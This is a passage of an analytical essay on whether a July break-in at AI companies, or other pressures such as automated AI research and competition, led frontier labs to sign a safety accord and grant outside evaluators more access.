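The July break-in probably made rivals more willing to cooperate. Amodei names it as one of two reasons for proposing a slower pace, and Altman promised evaluators more access after details of the attack had alarmed the industry. But too much happened at once to separate the break-in's effect from that of other events.

Amodei's other reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. The July statement is also about automated research and does not mention the break-in. Companies might have made many of the same proposals even without the break-in. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks, so signing may have helped to protect the company's reputation.

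Some of the cooperation had also started before the alarm. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of misalignment, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The alarm may have led companies to give outsiders desks inside their offices instead of occasional access.

Competition could also explain part of the response. Altman made the promise about evaluators in reply to Anthropic's. In the November essay, Amodei writes that other companies take more interest in a safety practice when job candidates say it persuaded them to choose Anthropic. Such imitation can improve safety without any agreement, but it works best for practices that are visible and fairly cheap, whereas committing a tenth of a company's computing power is expensive and hard for a job candidate to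 check.

A better test would compare companies that faced the same commercial pressures but learned of the attack at different times, or not at all. No such comparison exists, because everyone heard the news at the same time. Researchers could still follow several alarms over the next few years and record which promises companies kept. The first useful evidence will come when the accord's deadlines pass in December and January.

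The events of 2026 also involved alarm but not social breakdown. The government that hosted the accord was secure in office, and the companies that signed it were raising enormous sums. Nobody had to choose between paying for evaluators and rescuing a bank. These events therefore provide some evidence about whether fear can bring partners into an agreement, but almost none about how many would leave if their own institutions were failing.

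Even so, no joint research money has appeared, although the companies could easily have afforded a shared alignment fund and their own leaders were warning of catastrophe. Five months may be too soon to expect one, since the Alignment Project came 20 months after the Bletchley summit. But if no fund ever appears, there would be little joint research for upheaval to destroy, and the more serious loss would be the new oversight, which is still voluntary.
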